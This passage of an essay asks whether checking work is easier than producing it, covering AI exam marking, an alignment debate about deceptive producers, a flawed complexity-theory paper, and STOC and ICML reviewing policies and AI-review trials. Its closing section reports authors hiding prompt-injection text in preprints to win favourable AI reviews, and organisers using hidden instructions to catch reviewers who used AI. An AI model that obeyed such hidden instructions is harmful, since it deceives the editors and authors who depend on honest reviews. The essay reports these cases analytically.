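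*Explanation* is different because, as Williamson points out, a system could mark very accurately and still be impossible for students and the public to understand. It might, for example, ignore the second half of a script, and nobody could tell from the mark. A language model can write a justification, but that justification might not describe how the model arrived at the mark.

Some philosophers reply that human examiners cannot fully explain their judgments either, so it is a double standard to demand this of machines. Williamson cites Jocelyn Maclure's response that we should compare the machine with the institution around the examiner, not with one person's brain. Examination boards train examiners, compare their marks and have senior colleagues check them because individuals make mistakes. Maclure's argument answers the double-standard charge and also suggests a remedy. If an experienced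 examiner could justify or correct any machine mark by referring to the marking scheme, candidates would get most of what they now get from human marking.

Appeals are especially important. According to Schools Week, Jo Saxton, then Ofqual's chief regulator, put the number of scripts in one year at 15 million. If software marked only one script in a thousand badly, 15,000 scripts would still need correcting. Running the same program again would probably repeat the mistakes. Greater accuracy would reduce the number of successful appeals without removing the need for them.

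Machine marking could make appeals harder to run. Williamson warns that if machines took over most marking, fewer teachers would work as examiners and the education system would lose expertise. The remaining examiners would have to judge the most difficult cases with less practice.

However rarely a program errs, a person or organisation must take *responsibility* for its marks, because the program cannot answer to a candidate or pay compensation. An examination board could accept responsibility for its software's marks, as it already does for those of its examiners. It is harder to decide how closely people must supervise the software for that responsibility to be more than a formality. Reading every script would use up most of the savings, while checking only the overall statistics could miss a candidate whose mark was badly wrong. Williamson treats the amount of human involvement needed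 as an open question for the regulator.

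## Scientific papers: work that is harder to check than to produce

A scientific paper can take longer to check than to produce. A referee may need weeks to work through a proof that a language model produced in an hour. Examination boards, by contrast, can mark millions of scripts a year because an examiner reads a script much faster than the candidate wrote it.

People who expect checking to be easier than producing often have P versus NP in mind. In 2022 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that they misread it. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P ≠ NP, some of those problems are harder to solve than to check, but this implies nothing about the many tasks outside NP. Wentworth found the claim much less impressive when limited to problems that people had picked for being easy to check.

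### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample uses Turing's question of whether a program ever stops. Writing a program that stops is easy, since a single line that prints "done" will do, but no procedure can check, for every program, whether it stops.

Even a short program can be very hard to check. For example, a few lines of code can go through all combinations of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, and stop at the first one for which a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>. This program never stops, but nobody could be sure of that until mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which took them more than 350 years.

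As with RSA numbers, the producer can choose an easy case while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives.

### Sending unclear work back

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the example has little to do with the situations in which people delegate work. He argued that reviewing a paper is usually easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. People can also tell that software is useful to them even if they could not have written it.

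He compared the halting example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do that by making a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.000001 inches would take very precise instruments and an agreed definition of height, but the customer only needs to recognise easy cases and can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic.

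Christiano also argued that errors are usually easier to confirm than to find. It can be extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, because an attacker can hide one in a single place while the defender has to look everywhere. But once someone points out the flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly. If they can't follow the explanation, the finder can demonstrate the flaw by breaking into the system. Christiano had looked at results from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and he thought even laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

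Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes back when the producer may be trying to deceive. A dishonest author will send work that looks clear but is wrong, so the checker has no reason to return it. He also thought reviewing seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that under the same penalty nobody would feel competent to write one either. He thought that delegating work safely requires only that the checker have a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

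The chance of being caught deters people less when an attempt takes little effort and they have little to lose. If three referees each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 66%. If the author hides the error well enough to cut each referee's chance to 5%, the figure falls to 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> = 14%. That might still deter someone who writes two papers a year and has a reputation to lose. But someone who could generate 50 such papers with almost no effort, under unknown names, would get the error past the referees in about 43 of them.

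They also disagreed about what the lack of examples proves. Christiano had not come across a flaw that stayed hard to recognise after someone had explained it. Wentworth thought this was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. He mentioned jury trials, where one lawyer may correctly identify a hole in the other's case and the jurors still can't tell. A commenter objected that juries can go wrong for other reasons. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take people an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, especially in software, where a demonstration can settle the argument. That seems better than guessing, since the practical question is how often checking takes more work than producing, and how much more.

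### Claims that come with their proof

Some commenters on the exchange thought it conflated two tasks: determining whether a program halts, given only the program, and checking a proof that it halts, which a proof assistant can do quickly. The verifier in the definition of NP also receives evidence, called a witness. In the halting example, the producer supplies only a program, so the checker has to find the evidence.

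| Claim | Checking the claim alone | Checking it with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| this program halts | impossible in general | quick, given a formal proof |
| this program has a security flaw | search the whole program | quick, given a working attack |
| this argument contains an error | read the whole argument | usually quick, given the faulty step |
| this argument contains no errors | read the whole argument | quick only if a proof assistant can check it |

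Wentworth's objection is strongest for claims like the last one. A referee can show that a paper has an error by pointing to it, but an ordinary paper has no single passage that shows the rest is sound. Another commenter pointed out that correcting errors one at a time doesn't solve this problem. If a paper has eight errors and each round of checking removes half of those that remain, one is still left on average after three rounds, and the referees can't tell this paper from one with no errors. If the author designed the last error to escape these particular referees, further rounds may never remove it.

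Wentworth is right that checking is not always easier than producing, and his example proves it. But the example matters much less in practice if customers can insist on a proof that each program halts, because people who write sensible programs can usually explain why their programs halt. Christiano is also right that errors are easy to confirm, but someone has to find them first, and in science that is the job of referees. According to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026), graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of this work, nearly always without pay.

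Sometimes the process goes as Christiano described. *Retraction Note* (2026), a two-sentence notice, withdrew a report on theoretical computer science after an anonymous referee questioned one lemma. The lemma bounded a probability. The bound held overall but could fail once the outcomes of earlier random steps were known, and every result in the report needed it to hold even then.

### "SAT requires exhaustive search"

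In *SAT requires exhaustive search*, Xu and Zhou (2025) claimed to prove that for some puzzles no program can do substantially better than trying every possibility, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. The Springer journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* received the paper on 7 March 2025 and accepted it on 18 May.

The puzzles have n variables, each of which can take d values, and a list of constraints on which values may occur together. Trying everything takes d<sup>n</sup> steps. Xu and Zhou's main theorem is that no program can solve a certain family of these puzzles in d<sup>cn</sup> steps for any constant c below 1. Their argument goes roughly like this:

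1. Suppose some program does solve the puzzle in d<sup>cn</sup> steps.
2. Since d<sup>cn</sup> = d<sup>c</sup> × d<sup>c(n−1)</sup>, that is only enough time to solve d<sup>c</sup> smaller puzzles with one variable fewer.
3. The program can therefore try only d<sup>c</sup> of the d values for some variable x. With d = 100 and c = ½, for example, it tries 10 values and ignores 90.
4. A small change to a constraint on one of the ignored values can create a solution or destroy the only one, while the smaller puzzles stay exactly as they were.
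5. So the program cannot tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

The mistake is in the third step, which follows only if every program works by giving x a value and solving what remains. Xu and Zhou assumed this without proving that other methods are impossible. A proof is needed because some problems can be solved in other ways. For example, we can solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 by adding the two equations to get 2x = 14, without trying any values of x.

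When each constraint involves only two variables, the theorem is false as well as unproved. In 2005 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had published a method that takes about d<sup>0.8n</sup> steps. It splits the variables into three equal groups. For each group, it draws a point for every way of assigning values to the group's variables, 3 × d<sup>n/3</sup> points in all. It then joins two points from different groups if their assignments together break no constraint. Every constraint involves at most two variables, so any three points that are all joined to each other form a complete solution. A computer can find such a triangle among N points in about N<sup>2.4</sup> steps using fast matrix multiplication, and (d<sup>n/3</sup>)<sup>2.4</sup> = d<sup>0.8n</sup>.

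The referees could have learned of the problem from *Evaluating the Claims of “SAT Requires Exhaustive Search”*, in which Chavrimootoo, He and colleagues (2023) reported a flaw in the main theorems of an earlier version 15 months before the journal received the paper. Xu was also a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal, although according to a note in the paper he took no part in the decision to accept it.

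Eric Allender, a former editor of a complexity theory journal, recounts in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem* (2025) that he and Williams wrote to the editor-in-chief after publication and recommended a retraction. The editor-in-chief declined because he had found no evidence of misconduct. The complexity theorists whom Allender knew on the editorial board told him they had never heard of the paper. An appendix to the paper quoted the mathematician Gregory Chaitin as calling the work "truly revolutionary", but Chaitin told Allender that he had not read it and that the quotation was out of context.

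In September 2025, the journal published the objections in Allender and Williams's *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, but the original paper stayed in print. Aaronson, in *Updates!*, called the affair "a total breakdown of the peer review process".

Complexity theorists easily confirmed the flaw once they knew where to look. Under Aaronson's post, a reader explained it in four short points. But Xu and Zhou replied that Williams's method uses a great deal of memory and that researchers do not count such methods. Allender answered that their theorem has no condition about memory, and that Williams's article has more than 500 citations. Some readers still could not tell who was right, and others sided with Xu and Zhou. This gives some support to Wentworth's comparison with juries, because it shows that a flaw experts can easily confirm can still be hard to confirm for the person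 who has to act on it. The case does not test his worry about deception, because every referee could read the faulty assumption in the paper.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not directly settle the matter for satisfiability. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm works for formulas whose clauses have some fixed maximum length, while Xu and Zhou's satisfiability result allows clauses of any length.

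### STOC's limits on cheap papers

Journals in this field had to deal with papers that were easy to produce even before language models could write them. Three journals of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) limit each author to one submission in any 24 months for papers that claim to settle P versus NP or a similar question. Allender often refereed such papers himself because other referees were hard to find.

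In 2026 one of the field's leading conferences, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), introduced a limit that applies to papers on every subject. Its two previous editions each received about 800 submissions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC 2027's public list has 1,665. If three of the 99 programme committee members read each paper, each member would read about 50, up from 24, though they can ask outside experts for help.

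Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also rose, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Verma reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people.

STOC's organisers blame AI tools that let people make progress on important problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. They expect many mediocre papers as a result, but they also worry about good papers whose authors don't understand them. STOC exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other's talks, and these authors cannot answer questions about their papers. The committee voted to adopt the new rules as experiments.

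| Rule for STOC 2027 | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| at most five submissions per author | keeps the number low enough for proper discussion |
| authors give their names, and all must be human | people should stand behind their work, and it is easier to find referees without conflicts of interest |
| submissions are public | discourages unfinished drafts and lets referees use AI without breaching confidentiality |
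| an author explains the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes | gives evidence that somebody understands the work |
| authors and referees may both use AI, and must disclose it | AI can help with research, writing and checking |

Authors can use AI to prepare their slides, but STOC 2027's *Author Video Instructions* require a real author to appear on screen and give the talk. The video cannot supply a proof that is missing from the paper. Referees don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This is somewhat at odds with the organisers' assurance that they are mainly evaluating the paper.

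STOC 2027's *Call for Papers* also makes Christiano's advice a rule. Authors must present their main ideas clearly within the first 10 to 12 pages. Referees do not have to reconstruct the ideas from an opaque paper, and the committee can reject it for poor exposition alone. This moves work from the referee to the author. STOC may therefore turn away a correct but badly written proof, a loss that a conference with twice as many papers as before can probably tolerate.

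The video, by contrast, tests understanding, as oral examinations do in programming courses. It is weak evidence that a proof is correct, because people who understand their subject still make mistakes, and an AI-written proof that nobody can explain may be valid. A programme committee that only wanted true theorems would do better to ask for formal proofs, but the STOC committee also wants speakers.

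Lance Fortnow assessed the rules in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He likes the use of names, because somebody has to take responsibility for each paper, and he thinks the video will slow down people who generate papers from a few prompts. Faking a video of an author is possible but, for now, too expensive. He worries that judging people by their talks will hurt non-native English speakers, and that the limit of five may hurt students whose supervisors write a lot. The rules exempt minor copy-editing from disclosure, but Fortnow would have every paper include a statement about AI use, even if no AI was used.

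Submissions doubled despite the limit, though nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The organisers of FOCS, another major theory conference, have not yet chosen what to change. In *FOCS community survey*, open until 4 January 2027, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers how the conference's reviewing and format should change.

### Rules for authors and rules for reviewers

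Many schools let teachers mark with AI but forbid students to write with it. Some machine-learning conferences do roughly the opposite. ICML, for example, lets authors use AI to help write their papers, but in 2026 it allowed some reviewers only limited help from language models and the others none.

The reasons for the school's rule do not apply to authors. Other scientists want a paper for its results, so it matters much less who or what drafted the sentences. By the same reasoning, reviewers should be free to use AI if it leads to better judgments. Restrictions on reviewers need other reasons. One is confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a chatbot gives it to another company. STOC removed that reason by making its submissions public. Another reason is independence. Three reviewers who consult the same model may repeat the same mistake, and the editor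 would take their agreement for three separate opinions.

Easier production can also affect reviews. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes two problems on PREreview, a website where people publish reviews of papers that have not yet appeared in journals. Some reviewers post reviews that seem to be written by AI without declaring it. Others declare their use of AI but publish many reviews very quickly. PREreview now expects all reviews to be written by people, and it wants a policy that makes the use of AI clear without punishing anyone.

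ICLR offered authors free AI comments from a Google system for one week before the 2027 deadline, as Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*. Reviewers cannot see the comments, so authors risk nothing by asking for them. CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, is instead trying several AI tools within its reviewing process, while people remain responsible for it, as Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*.

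### Trials of AI reviewing

Conference organisers have tested AI in several roles, from advising human reviewers to writing whole reviews. In 2025, ICLR ran a randomized trial covering about 20,000 reviews, in which a language model read some of the reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews.

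AAAI went further for its 2026 conference and added one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, to the human reviews of each paper. The system reviewed about 23,000 papers in less than a day. In a later survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. These were opinions, though, and an author may like a review that is wrong.

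In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) describes an experiment at ICML's 2026 conference, which involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. ICML randomly assigned a subset of reviewers to either a rule that banned language models entirely or one that allowed limited help from them. The rule had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or which papers ICML accepted. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer.

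The difference may be small partly because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted to at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 people answered, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The experiment compared two policies as people actually followed them, which is the comparison a conference needs when choosing a policy, but it could not show how much AI changes a review or whether ICML accepted the right papers.

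Google's tool for authors has the most encouraging results. In a trial with STOC authors, 94% of participants found its comments helpful and 85% said their papers became clearer. After a larger trial at ICML, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said it had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments. These figures are self-reported, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. But Christiano's point about errors applies best to this task, because the tool has to find a possible gap, the author can confirm or dismiss it, and a false alarm takes little time to dismiss.

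Scoring papers is harder to do well. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave a paper the same score in all ten attempts only 56.5% of the time. Ten identical scores is a strict test. If the model had the same independent chance q of giving its usual score each time, then q<sup>10</sup> = 0.565 and q is about 94%. The real chance must vary from paper to paper. Inconsistent scores probably matter most for papers near the borderline, where one point can decide the result, but consistent scores can also be wrong.

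Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. Voss also mentions that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, found more than 50 invented claims in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and that several human reviewers had missed them. Checking whether a cited paper exists is tedious for people and easy for software, so it seems a good part of reviewing to automate first.

Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that 17 preprints from 14 institutions contained instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable comments, hidden in text too small or too pale for people to notice. In 2026 ICML's organisers used the same technique to catch reviewers who relied on AI. They hid instructions in submitted papers so that a chatbot's review would contain telltale phrases, and they rejected nearly 500 papers by authors who had agreed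 to review without AI and then used it.

Software can remove hidden text before a model processes the paper, but stopping authors from tailoring the visible text to what the model scores highly is much harder. If a conference scores papers with a publicly available model, authors can rescore their drafts at home, just as students can with essays. STOC's limit of five submitted papers per author does not restrict how many drafts they test.
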